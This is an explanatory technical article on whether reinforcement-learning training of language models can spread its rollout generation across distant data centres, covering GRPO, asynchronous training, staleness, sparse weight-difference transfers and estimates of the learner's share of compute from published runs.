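# Whether reinforcement learning will stay generation-heavy enough to spread across sites

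## How reinforcement learning splits between sites

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. For example, a language model tries to fix a bug in some software. A checker scores the result, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply RL after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large set of documents.

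Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) need different hardware. Pretraining is a single job in which all the chips constantly exchange results, so it normally needs one cluster with very fast internal links. The weight updates in RL are the same kind of job, but RL also has to generate the attempts it learns from. This work resembles serving a model to customers, because many copies of the model run in parallel without exchanging anything. Generating attempts takes most of the processor time in many current RL runs, so an operator can spread most of such a run across distant data centres and keep only the updates in one place.

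It is less clear whether this will last. Updates could come to need more compute relative to the attempts. Tasks that run for days could make data from older versions of the model a serious problem. Rewards for single steps, teaching by a second model, learning from live users and a return to bigger pretraining runs could each change the balance. The question concerns a single operator that owns or rents several sites. Using anonymous volunteers' machines brings problems, such as cheating, that an operator does not face on hardware it controls.

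### The training loop

The *policy* is the model being trained, at a given version of its weights. One pass of the loop begins with a batch of prompts, each describing a task. The *generator*, the machines that run the policy, produces a group of *rollouts* for every prompt. A rollout (called a "trajectory" in some papers) is one complete attempt at the task, including tool calls and their results. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a coding model, the policy works inside a copy of a codebase, where it can read and edit files, run shell commands and search the web. A long task may take hundreds of tool calls. The outcome then receives a numerical reward, which in Cursor's case covers correctness, succinctness and conformance to good engineering practice.

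Raw rewards are a poor guide on their own, since almost any attempt at an easy task scores well. The usual remedy is to compare each rollout with the others in its group. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models. Its central quantity is the *advantage* of rollout i:

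Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a group contains eight rollouts of one task, and two pass the tests (reward 1) while six fail (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal.

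The *learner* is the set of machines that compute gradients from the rollouts and update the weights. It raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest. For each token, it also divides the probability under the current weights by the probability under the older weights that GRPO uses as its reference. It clips this ratio (Miahi and Belilovsky set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28), which restrains how far one batch can move the policy. The learner then sends the new weights to the generator, a step called *weight synchronisation*, and the loop starts again.

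Cursor uses a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by σ, because when every rollout in a group is equally correct, the division magnifies trivial differences in behaviour. The variant also drops a term that standardises for length. Neither change affects what the machines send each other. GRPO's use of groups is the feature that matters for splitting work between sites, because the generator has to produce several rollouts for each prompt. In return, the method needs no second network to estimate how good a situation is.

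### What must stay in one cluster

In ordinary pretraining, each group of chips computes a gradient on its own slice of the data, and all the groups combine their gradients before any of them takes the next step. Miahi and Belilovsky put the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model at 128 GB in 32-bit precision, so a plain exchange among four training workers moves hundreds of gigabytes every time. A big model also has to be split across several chips, which pass intermediate results to each other during each calculation. Work is *tightly coupled* when it needs such constant, high-bandwidth, low-delay communication.

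The learner in an RL run is tightly coupled for the same reasons, but the generator is not tightly coupled between sites. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the cloud company Modal, uses the term "island" for the unit that can move, which is a server or a local group of servers that together run one version of the policy. A large model may still need fast links inside an island, but islands do not calculate anything jointly. Each one receives a version of the weights and returns finished rollouts with some metadata.

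How far an operator can exploit this depends on how it assigns generation and learning to chips. In a shared layout, which *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls time-sharing, the generator and learner take turns on the same chips. Synchronising weights then adds very little overhead, because the weights hardly move. But generation and learning cannot overlap, and the whole run stays at the learner's site.

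A separated layout runs the generator and the learner on different chips. This alone achieves little if the learner waits for a full batch of rollouts and the generator then waits for new weights, because one side is always idle. The waits can be long. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 3.7 hours to generate a batch of 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and about 28 minutes on eight. Rollouts also vary widely in length, and the advantages for a group can't be computed until its slowest rollout finishes.

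*Asynchronous RL* removes most of this waiting. The generator continuously writes rollouts into a buffer while the learner trains on those that arrived earlier, and the generator receives new weights when they are ready. Every library in Hugging Face's survey that truly overlaps the two jobs runs them on separate hardware. The drawback is *staleness*, the number of weight updates between the version of the model that produced a rollout and the version being trained on it. Training on rollouts from the current version is *on-policy*, and training on rollouts from an older version or another model is *off-policy*. A buffer that runs one batch ahead adds at most one update of staleness. A deeper buffer keeps the learner busy through longer delays but allows older data into training.

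Some systems, including Cursor's, go further and load new weights into the generator in the middle of a rollout, so that later tokens come from a newer policy. The asynchronous layout is attractive for a distant site because a slow transfer makes the data somewhat older but does not stop any machine from working.

### Three conditions, and the size of the cluster

An RL run is *dispersible* if it can use several distant sites with little loss of speed or quality. That requires three things. Generation has to be a large part of the work, or there is little to move to other sites. The training method has to tolerate delay, because rollouts from far away arrive late. And the messages have to be small enough for the links between sites, given how often the learner updates the weights. A method can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. For example, an algorithm that spent 95% of its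 processor time on generation would still belong in one cluster if it could only learn from rollouts made with the latest weights.

The first condition can be given a number. The *learner share* is the learner's fraction of the accelerator time that a run needs when neither side waits for the other (accelerators are GPUs and similar AI chips). If both sides use the same kind of chip, then

tightly coupled demand = learner share × fleet size

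Suppose a fleet has 100,000 accelerators and the learner uses 20% of them. One cluster must hold those 20,000, and the other 80,000 can be elsewhere. If the learner's share then falls to 10% while the fleet grows to 400,000, a larger fraction of the fleet can be spread across sites, but the single cluster must double to 40,000. Checking whether a site is big enough for the learner therefore requires multiplying the share by the fleet size, because the share alone only gives the fraction of the fleet that can be elsewhere. Arguments about whether RL "still needs" giant clusters go wrong when they confuse the learner's share with the size of its cluster.

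The formula treats the learner as indivisible, which is normal today, but there is some evidence that this need not always hold. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems using four training workers. Each worker took four or eight steps alone before exchanging a compressed record of its changes with the others. Final accuracy was within the normal run-to-run variation of the same scheme without compression. For the 7-billion-parameter model, compression reduced each worker's record from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. However, the four workers were GPUs inside one machine, so the experiment measured the reduction in data but did not test training over a slow link. Whether a very large learner could work this way is closely tied to the prospects of pretraining across several sites.

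### A trillion-parameter run across regions

In the production training of Composer 2, Cursor ran the generator outside the learner's cluster. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. After further pretraining on code, Cursor ran asynchronous RL on four separate services: training, inference (the generator), task environments and evaluation. The production job used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. The CPUs ran the environments, each a virtual machine with a full development setup, including a browser.

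Cursor got its inference from Fireworks AI, a company that sells inference capacity, on clusters in the United States and Europe. At every training step, each process in the learner compared its new weights with its previous upload and sent only the difference to Amazon's S3 storage service. For the whole trillion-parameter model, these differences totaled "a handful of gigabytes", even though training adjusted all the parameters. Each inference cluster downloaded the chain of differences and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster. Compression and upload ran in the background, so the learner didn't have to pause for them.

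The division also kept failures from spreading. Cursor writes that the inference and environment services went down partly or completely many times without ending the training job. That resilience is much harder to achieve in a tightly coupled job, because a dead chip interrupts the calculation of every chip that depends on it.

This is strong evidence on the second and third conditions. The policy improved throughout the run, using data that arrived from other continents with some delay, and the messages were tiny compared with the model. The evidence on the first condition is weaker because Cursor's description of the infrastructure doesn't include the number of GPUs on each side or a comparison run at a single site, so any loss from the distance remains unmeasured.

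*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller trial of the idea, in which a central, trusted learner trained a 32-billion-parameter model with RL on rollouts from volunteers around the world. Relay servers carried complete copies of the weights, and each 62 GB transfer took 14 minutes on average, according to Miahi and Belilovsky.

### Why the weight differences are small

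In high precision, an update changes nearly every weight. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of parameters receive a non-zero gradient at each step. The savings appear only when the learner converts its weights for the generator to use. The learner keeps a master copy in a 32-bit format (FP32), while the generator runs on a lower-precision copy, typically in the 16-bit format BF16. BF16 stores the fraction of a number in only seven bits, which leaves 128 steps between one power of two and the next. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size is usually lost in rounding.

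RL changes are that small because of how the optimiser works. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradients by a running measure of their size, so a weight moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003. For a weight of 0.01, which is near the median in the models they examined, the BF16 value changes only after a movement of about 0.00004, or about thirteen steps in the same direction. The master copy records all the small movements, and they reach the generator later, a few weights at a time, once they are large enough to change the BF16 values.

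PULSE, the method Miahi and Belilovsky built on this effect, sends the positions and new values of the changed weights. The receiver overwrites those entries and ends up with exactly the same copy as from a full transfer. To measure how much needs sending, Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from three model families, for 400 steps each on competition mathematics. On average, about 99% of the BF16 weights were bit-for-bit identical from one step to the next, and even the worst steps stayed above 98%. In a live run over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models, the average upload was 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full weights.

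Larger models behave similarly. Hu and colleagues measured five kinds of RL on a 30-billion-parameter model, including an asynchronous one and one with tool use, and found 99.3% to 99.4% of the BF16 weights unchanged in all five. In models from 8 to 671 billion parameters, they found at least 98% unchanged. The changes are spread thinly across the whole network, and nearly every block of weights contains a few. To save traffic, a system therefore has to track individual weights rather than skip whole blocks.

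If a fraction ρ of N weights changes, and each changed weight takes two bytes for its value and four for its position, the message takes 6ρN bytes. A full copy takes 2N bytes, so the message is smaller by a factor of 1/(3ρ). At ρ = 1% that factor is 33, whereas it would be 100 if the message didn't have to include positions. Better encoding recovers much of that difference. Positions compress well when a system stores the distance from one changed weight to the next, and Hu and colleagues calculate a reduction of about 100 times at ρ = 0.62% with both positions and values compressed.

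Reported savings vary accordingly. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AReaL-DTE* that under 2% of BF16 weights changed between versions in four workloads, and their compressed files were about 16 times smaller than the full ones. Fireworks AI has published figures for what it calls a sample setup, which it does not identify as Composer 2. The company sells the product these figures support, but they are useful mainly because they give both the full and compressed sizes for a model of about a terabyte.

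| Source | Model | Full weights | Difference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 108 MB | live run, average |
| Peng and colleagues | 30 billion | about 44.5 GB | 2.53–2.87 GB | experiments |
| Hu and colleagues | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | about 31 GB | calculated for 0.77% changed, before compression |
| Fireworks AI | not named | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB | vendor's sample setup, average |
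| Cursor | 1.04 trillion | not given | "a handful of gigabytes" | production run |

Cursor's differences are the smallest relative to model size, plausibly in part because coarser number formats round away more of the small weight changes. On the same 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that 2.43% of the weights changed at each synchronisation in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16), 0.61% in BF16 and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8. Cursor ran the expert layers, which hold most of such a model's weights, in a 4-bit format during generation. Cursor does not specify in its report which format the uploaded differences used, so this explanation is an inference.

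Several changes in training practice would make the differences grow. A higher learning rate would do this most directly because it enlarges every step, but rates above about 0.000005 made RL unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests. Longer gaps between synchronisations also enlarge each message, but slowly. More than 98% of the weights were still unchanged after eight steps, and about 97% after 32. Sending one message every eight steps therefore transfers less data than sending one every step, but the generator works with older weights. If the generator ran in FP32, almost no weights would stay unchanged.

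The effect of changing the optimiser is harder to assess. The argument about step sizes is specific to Adam, and Miahi and Belilovsky warn that it may not hold for alternatives such as the newer Muon. Jiang says that some model developers have begun to use Muon after pretraining, and lists its effect on the differences as an open question. Pretraining is a clearer exception. Its learning rates are 100 to 1,000 times higher than those of RL, by Miahi and Belilovsky's estimate, so many more weights would cross a rounding boundary at each step.

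### How long a transfer takes

Fireworks' two sizes allow a simple calculation. A full copy of 1,024 GiB is about 8.8 trillion bits, and the average difference of 20.3 GiB is about 174 billion. On a link that carries nothing else and runs at its full rate, the times are:

| | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy (1,024 GiB) | about 15 minutes | about 88 seconds |
| Difference (20.3 GiB) | about 17 seconds | about 2 seconds |

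Real systems take longer. Fireworks says distributing a new version to clusters around the world takes "a few minutes end to end", so at these rates most of the delay must come from steps other than the transfer itself. The learner has to find the changed weights, compress them and write them to storage, and each site has to fetch, unpack and install them. Peng and colleagues focus on this local work. The learner and the generator usually arrange the same weights differently across their chips. Comparing versions directly also requires storing the entire previous model, so their system instead recalculates the old weights by running the Adam update backwards, one piece at a time. Over links limited to between 0.1 and 10 Gb/s, it delivered updates up to 3.2 times faster than PULSE, which already sends only the changes.

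Fireworks also sends a complete copy at intervals and only the differences in between. Sending a difference instead of a complete copy saves 98%, and Fireworks reports a total saving of 94% over 50 steps. The gap between the two figures corresponds to about two complete copies in the 50 steps.

The staleness that a transfer adds is roughly its duration divided by the time between weight updates. If the learner updates the weights every five minutes, a 15-minute transfer adds about three updates of staleness, a transfer of a few minutes adds one at most, and a 17-second transfer adds almost nothing. At 100 Gb/s, even the full copy adds less than a third of an update. Sending small differences instead of the full copy therefore makes ordinary internet and cloud connections good enough. An operator with fast private links between its sites depends much less on the differences being small, and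 could probably tolerate an optimiser that made them larger.

Rollouts travel in the opposite direction from the weights and, according to Hu and colleagues, usually need less bandwidth. Hugging Face's example batch holds about 16 million tokens. At eight bytes per token, enough to store its identity and probability, the batch is about 130 MB. Some batches are much larger. Hugging Face mentions tens of gigabytes for very long contexts, and some systems for mixture-of-experts models also return a record of which experts handled each token. A 20 GB batch would take 16 seconds to send at 10 Gb/s, about as long as Fireworks' average weight difference would take.

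## What sets the learner's share of the compute

In measured RL runs, generation usually takes more machine time than learning, and sometimes ten times as much, even though learning takes about three times as many operations per token. A language model with N active parameters (the ones it uses for any given token) needs about 2N operations to generate a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N. The forward pass takes 2N, as in generation, and the backward pass takes about 4N because it calculates gradients for both the weights and the intermediate results. If the learner trains once on every generated token, it performs three quarters of all the operations, and it would need most of the chips if the number of operations alone determined the split.

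The learner's share of the compute depends on how well each job uses a chip. When the learner processes a rollout, all the tokens already exist, so it works on thousands of them in parallel and uses each weight fetched from memory in many calculations. The generator has to *decode*, or produce tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, it reads the weights again, along with the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far. Memory speed therefore limits decoding, and most of the arithmetic units sit idle.

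Nvidia's H800 can do far more arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory than decoding a single rollout requires. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system used at Alibaba, lists the chip at 989.5 trillion operations per second and 3.35 terabytes of memory traffic per second, or about 295 operations per byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, or one operation per byte. An H800 would thus have to decode about 295 rollouts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. That figure is too low, because it leaves out reads of the KV cache. Each rollout has its own cache, so batching does not reduce those reads per rollout.

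### From operations to machine time

*Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a job achieves. Call it u_G for the generator and u_L for the learner. The balance also depends on the *acceptance rate* a, the fraction of generated rollouts that the learner trains on, and on e, the number of passes the learner makes over each accepted rollout. For each generated token, the generator needs machine time proportional to 2N / u_G, and the learner needs time proportional to 6N·a·e / u_L. Dividing the first by the second gives:

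generation time / learning time = u_L / (3·a·e·u_G)

The learner's share is 1 / (1 + this ratio). N cancels, so a larger model changes this share only if it changes one of the other quantities. The formula assumes that both sides use the same kind of chip and that rejected rollouts are as long as accepted ones.

Two invented cases show how far the share can move. Both assume a 1,000 MW fleet in which every accelerator draws the same power.

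| | Slow generator | Fast generator |
|---|---|---|
| Learner utilisation, u_L | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Generator utilisation, u_G | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance rate, a | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Passes, e | 1 | 1 |
| Generation time / learning time | 5.8 | 0.73 |
| Learner share | about 15% | about 58% |
| Power needed in one cluster | about 146 MW | about 578 MW |
| Power that can be elsewhere | about 854 MW | about 422 MW |

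The learner is the same in both cases. If the operator decodes four times as efficiently and wastes fewer rollouts, the single site it has to build becomes four times as large.

Because the quantities multiply, reducing the chip time for generation by a factor of f relative to learning reduces the ratio by the same factor. In the slow-generator case, generation would have to become 5.8 times faster relative to learning before the two sides needed equal numbers of chips. A twofold improvement would raise the learner share only from 15% to about 26%.

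### Recomputed probabilities and tool output

Real learners do more than the 6N operations per token. GRPO's probability ratio, for example, requires each token's probability under the older weights. The generator has already computed this probability, but generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), points out. A learner can avoid the mismatch by recomputing the probabilities itself. Some methods also run a frozen reference model over every rollout.

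Each additional forward pass adds 2N operations per token. With r such passes over an accepted rollout, 3·e in the formula becomes 3·e + r. A single pass at the learner's usual utilisation raises the learner share from 15% to 19% in the slow-generator case, and from 58% to 65% in the fast one. Forward passes don't change the weights, though, so an operator short of space in the main cluster could run some of them elsewhere. Methods that use a learned critic add more work to the learner.

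Tool output also shifts the balance towards the learner. The policy did not generate this part of the rollout, so the generator only has to *prefill* it, which means reading the tokens in parallel, at far higher utilisation than decoding. The learner does not train the model to predict the tool output, but it still has to run both the forward and backward passes through it, because the policy's later tokens depend on it.

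Suppose a rollout contains k tokens of tool output for each generated token, and the generator prefills p tokens for each one it generates, at utilisation u_P. Then:

generation time / learning time = u_L·(1/u_G + p/u_P) / (3·a·e·(1 + k))

With perfect caching, the generator reads each piece of tool output once, so p equals k. In the slow-generator case, with three tokens of tool output per generated token and a prefill utilisation of 0.35, the learner share rises from 15% to 32%. Caching is often imperfect, and an agent that takes dozens of turns may have to reread much of its history. If the generator prefills 20 tokens for each one it generates, the learner share falls back to 15%.

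Prefill can occupy a large part of the generator. In a coding run described in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Chen, Cheang and Patel assigned half the generator's GPUs to prefill alone. Prefill also suits different chips from the rest of generation. Gao and colleagues compared two H800s with six H20s, a cheaper chip with much less arithmetic power but faster memory, at about equal total cost. On a game with many turns, the H800s took as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s. On mathematics problems with few turns and long reasoning, the H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s. If a fleet mixes chips this way, the learner's and generator's shares need to be measured in watts or money rather than number of chips, because the chips are not equivalent.

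### Shares of time

When the generator and learner take turns on the same chips, the simplest measurement is how long each phase lasts. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, timed RL on 32-billion-parameter models at ByteDance. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SortedRL*, give a figure for rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues profiled an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, using 32 H800s. Gholipour and colleagues timed 60 training steps on workloads taken from production traffic. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, used the smallest setup, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with four A40 GPUs.

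| Source | Workload | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues | code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues | 32,000 tokens or longer | over 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% |
| Gao and colleagues | software bugs, up to 32,000 tokens | 54% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | long reasoning | 58% |
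| Gholipour and colleagues | ordinary production responses | 49% |
| Jiang and colleagues | mathematics, small model | at least 50% |

Zhang and colleagues describe their 70% as a share of training time in one place and of computational resources in another, so it is the least certain entry. In the other rows, subtracting generation from 100% does not give the learner share. For example, in Gao and colleagues' successful steps, learning took 23% of the time and starting the task environments took 15%. Learning made up 30% of the time spent on generation and learning alone. When environments failed, the average step lengthened from 366 to 513 seconds, and setting up environments took most of the rollout time.

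Generation's share of the time also overstates its share of the computing, because many chips sit idle while the slowest rollouts finish. In one of Zhang and colleagues' batches of 512, 80% of the rollouts finished within 3,000 tokens, while a few continued to the limit. He and colleagues measured a run in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. They put total idle time at over 46% in leading systems of this type. If all that idle time fell within generation, the 9% of time left over in their mathematics run would be about 17% of the busy time, and the 16% left over in the code run about 30%.

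Better scheduling can remove much of this waiting. SortedRL gives the generator more prompts than it can handle at once, interrupts generation when enough rollouts are complete, and trains on the short ones first. It can save the unfinished rollouts and resume them later. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced the idle fraction from 74% to under 6%. The learner still does the same amount of arithmetic, so its share of the time rises.

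### Shares of GPUs

A separated layout shows the learner's share more directly, because the operator has to decide how to divide the GPUs between generation and the learner. Idle time then shows whether the split was right. Chen and colleagues ran four such experiments with large open models on software tasks. In all four, the learner spent much of its time waiting for rollouts.

The first run used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. The learner had 64 H200 GPUs and the generator had 192. Each training batch contained 32 problems with 16 rollouts each. Because the slowest rollouts took so long, the system started more than it needed and discarded the unfinished and failed ones, 60% of the total, once the batch was full. The learner consumed 2.75 rollouts per second while computing, but the generator delivered only 1.95, so the learner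 waited 30% of the time.

These figures are enough to estimate the split at which neither side would wait:

3 × (2.75 / 1.95) ≈ 4.2 generator GPUs per learner GPU

The learner share is then 1 / 5.2, or about 19%. This assumes that each side's speed grows in proportion to its number of GPUs, which is only approximately true. The learner needs a minimum number of GPUs to hold the model, and adding generator GPUs does little to speed up a single long rollout.

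In this run, the learner had 25% of the GPUs but needed about 19%. With 40% of the rollouts accepted, it performed about 55% of the operations, ignoring prefill and assuming that discarded rollouts took as much compute to generate as accepted ones. Only the 19% figure is useful for deciding how large the central cluster should be.

The same method works for the other runs. Multiplying the learner's GPU count by the fraction of time it was busy gives the number of GPUs it would have needed if it had never waited.

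| Run | Model | Learner GPUs | Generator GPUs | Learner waiting | Estimated learner share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 | 192 | 30% | 19% |
| 2 | GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74% | 17–21% |
| 3 | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32, later 48 | 24 | 30–60% | 35–58% |
| 4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 32 | 64 | 60% | 17% |

The GLM-5 run wasted rollouts on problems the model always solved. On average, 55% of the problems were solved on all 16 attempts, and the system filtered out those rollouts because their rewards didn't differ, which left nothing to learn from. The generator was busy, but the learner could process usable rollouts five times as fast as they arrived. The fourth run saved unfinished rollouts for later instead of discarding them, yet the learner's estimated share of the compute was still close to that in the first run.

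The third run is the outlier, because the estimate suggests that its learner needed between a third and more than half of the total GPUs. The learner also had more GPUs than the generator throughout, yet Chen and colleagues call the run generation-bound like the others. "Generation-bound" therefore means only that a particular split left the run short of rollouts, which can happen even when learning needs most of the chips. Unlike the others, this run used newer GB300 chips, allowed rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens, and generated in a 16-bit format rather than the faster 8-bit FP8. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences, so it is weak evidence for a high learner share in a well-tuned system, but it does rule out treating 15–20% as a constant.

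By contrast, the largest run with a published split suggests that the learner needs a smaller share. Gao and colleagues trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Alibaba's coding product Qoder on more than 3,000 GPUs. They used five generator GPUs for each learner GPU, so the learner had 17% of the total. Even so, it waited for rollouts for up to 62% of an iteration. They estimate that removing the waits would shorten training by 22%. If the learner was idle for 22% of the whole run, it needed only about 13% of the GPUs. In the worst iteration, it would have needed about 7%.

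Both the learner and the generator may have plenty of room to improve. In Chen and colleagues' first run, the learner's utilisation was 10.5%. With an acceptance rate of 0.4 and a ratio of 4.2, the formula then gives a generator utilisation of about 2% on the same scale. The two inefficiencies largely cancel in the ratio. Raising only the learner's utilisation, to 35%, would cut the learner's share from 19% to about 7%, while raising only the generator's, to 20%, would increase the learner's share to about 70%. The measured shares therefore partly reflect where engineers have spent their effort so far.

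### What would raise the learner's share

Much current research aims to reduce the compute that generation needs. Gholipour and colleagues found 86 works on the subject from January 2024 to September 2026. A successful method would increase the learner's share of the compute, unless it reduced the learner's work by at least the same proportion.

Faster decoding meets that condition. In *speculative decoding*, a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks all the guesses in one parallel pass. Checking several tokens takes about as much memory traffic as generating one, so correct guesses add almost no time. RhymeRL, the system in He and colleagues' paper, takes its guesses from earlier rollouts of the same prompt. A training run may return to each prompt 50 to 100 times. Because the updates between visits are small, 75% to 95% of the tokens in a response could be reused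 from the previous one. With a scheduler that balances long rollouts against short ones, RhymeRL made training up to 2.6 times faster than existing systems, though the gain from decoding alone is smaller.

Speculation may work less well in the asynchronous runs that matter most for distant sites. Gholipour and colleagues predict that the guesses will become less accurate as the policy moves further from the version that produced them. The systems they reviewed usually report accuracy as a single average over training, which would hide such a decline.

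Low-precision generation helps for a similar reason. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit weights roughly halves the memory traffic for weights, so it can at most double the speed of a decoder limited by that traffic. But the measured shares already include much of this gain. Chen and colleagues describe FP8 generation with 16-bit training as a common setup, and three of their four runs used it. Going down to 4 bits could at most double the speed again, while widening the gap between the probabilities that the generator and learner calculate. Some systems also train in FP8, which speeds up the learner and offsets part of the effect.

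Early pruning stops rollouts that are unlikely to be useful. If the system would have discarded them anyway, pruning saves only generation, so the learner's share of the compute rises. If the learner trains on the shortened rollouts, generation and training both use less compute. ESPO, a method covered by Gholipour and colleagues, saves both because it treats a stopped rollout as a failure and trains on it. It generated over 20% fewer tokens and still improved accuracy. Stopping the same proportion of rollouts at random scored 42.4% on a mathematics competition, against 46.3% for ESPO, so the gain came from choosing the right rollouts to stop.

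Choosing better tasks raises the share only under a similar condition. Suppose the policy solves a task with probability p, and the generator makes G independent attempts. The chance that all the attempts get the same result, and so teach nothing, is:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts get the same result is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 66% when p is 0.95. Generating such groups and then dropping them lowers the acceptance rate. Predicting which tasks will produce them, and skipping those tasks, reduces generation without changing the learner's batches. Gholipour and colleagues report that one method of this type, GRESO, needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts with no loss of quality. The gain is limited because the acceptance rate cannot exceed 1. In the slow-generator case, perfect selection would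 double the learner's share to 30%.

VIGOR, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, saves compute but has little effect on the learner's share of it. It makes a few attempts at every task in a batch, keeps the tasks whose rewards vary most, and gives them more attempts in the next round. A 3-billion-parameter model reached its target accuracy in mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts, and an 8-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's final coding score with 1.49 times fewer. Because the learner trains on all the rollouts that VIGOR generates, needing fewer of them reduces generation and training by a similar proportion, and the learner's cluster shrinks too.

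Reusing rollouts has the most direct effect, because each extra pass over the same rollouts adds learner compute without adding generation. Four passes instead of one would raise the learner share in the slow-generator case from 15% to 41%. Some methods keep a buffer of old rollouts to reuse. POPO, according to Gholipour and colleagues, replaces uninformative groups with older, useful ones. It matched methods that generate replacements, with about 30% as many rollouts. Rollout Replay excludes rollouts more than ten steps old and mixes the rest with fresh ones. With the same number of fresh rollouts, it improved a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 4.35 percentage points. Reuse is limited because stale data can harm training.

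Multiplying the published gains together would greatly overstate the total. Scheduling, early stopping and speculation all recover time lost to the longest rollouts, so using one leaves less for the others to recover. The published figures also measure different things. Gholipour and colleagues cite a system, DORA, that made generation up to 8.2 times faster but training as a whole only 2.12 times faster. The learner's share depends on the generation speedup, which many papers omit. Of the 80 methods Gholipour and colleagues compare, 67 report either faster execution or lower data needs, but not both.

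### What would lower the learner's share

Longer reasoning is the best-documented influence that raises generation's share. In He and colleagues' experiments, generation rose from between 84% and 91% of the time to over 95% when the token limit increased from 16,000 to 32,000 or more. Gholipour and colleagues saw a rise from 49% to 58% with longer reasoning on otherwise similar work. The share rises because longer rollouts lower the generator's utilisation. They take up more KV cache, so fewer fit in memory at once, and each reading of the weights produces fewer tokens. A higher token count alone would not raise generation's share, because it gives both the generator and the learner more to process. The learner can still process a long rollout in parallel.

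Training tends to lengthen the rollouts. In a run by He and colleagues, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps. A split of compute that suits the start of a run may therefore leave the learner short of data later. When longer agent tasks add mostly tool output, the learner's share may rise or fall, depending on how much of the history the generator has to read again. In Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 run, the average number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51, which shifted the generator's work towards prefill.

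Harder tasks lower the acceptance rate if the system discards groups in which every attempt fails. At a success rate of 2%, only 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. The generator would then produce more than six groups for each one the learner could use. Tasks that are too easy cause the same waste, as the GLM-5 run shows. Developers can avoid both extremes by matching tasks to the model's current ability, but that ability changes during training. In Chen and colleagues' first run, the number of groups with no successes jumped after the first update.

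Larger groups are a common remedy for hard tasks. For writing GPU code, Chen and colleagues give the example of 64 attempts per problem, compared with the usual 8 or 16. At a success rate of 2%, 73% of groups of 64 contain at least one success. If the learner trains on complete groups, the higher acceptance rate raises the learner's share of the compute. Larger groups raise generation's share only when the learner trains on a selection from each group. PODS, another method in Gholipour and colleagues' survey, lowers the acceptance rate by design: it generates a large batch and trains on the subset whose rewards differ most. It reached its best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster.

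Some ways of finishing a batch sooner also require more generation. Gao and colleagues start more rollouts than they need and stop the rest once enough have finished, which made the generation phase up to 1.62 times faster in their tests. The abandoned rollouts increase the generation compute used per accepted rollout. An operator with spare capacity at distant sites might accept this, because the extra generation adds no work for the central cluster.

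Better learner utilisation would reduce the learner's share of compute without changing the training method. Utilisation was only 10.5% in Chen and colleagues' first run, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. It was low partly because they deliberately gave up learner efficiency to relieve the shortage of rollouts. The learner also moved optimiser data and intermediate results to CPU memory to fit the model on 64 GPUs, which usually slows training. A developer that trains at much larger scale has strong reasons to fix such problems, since the learner's chips need the most expensive networking.

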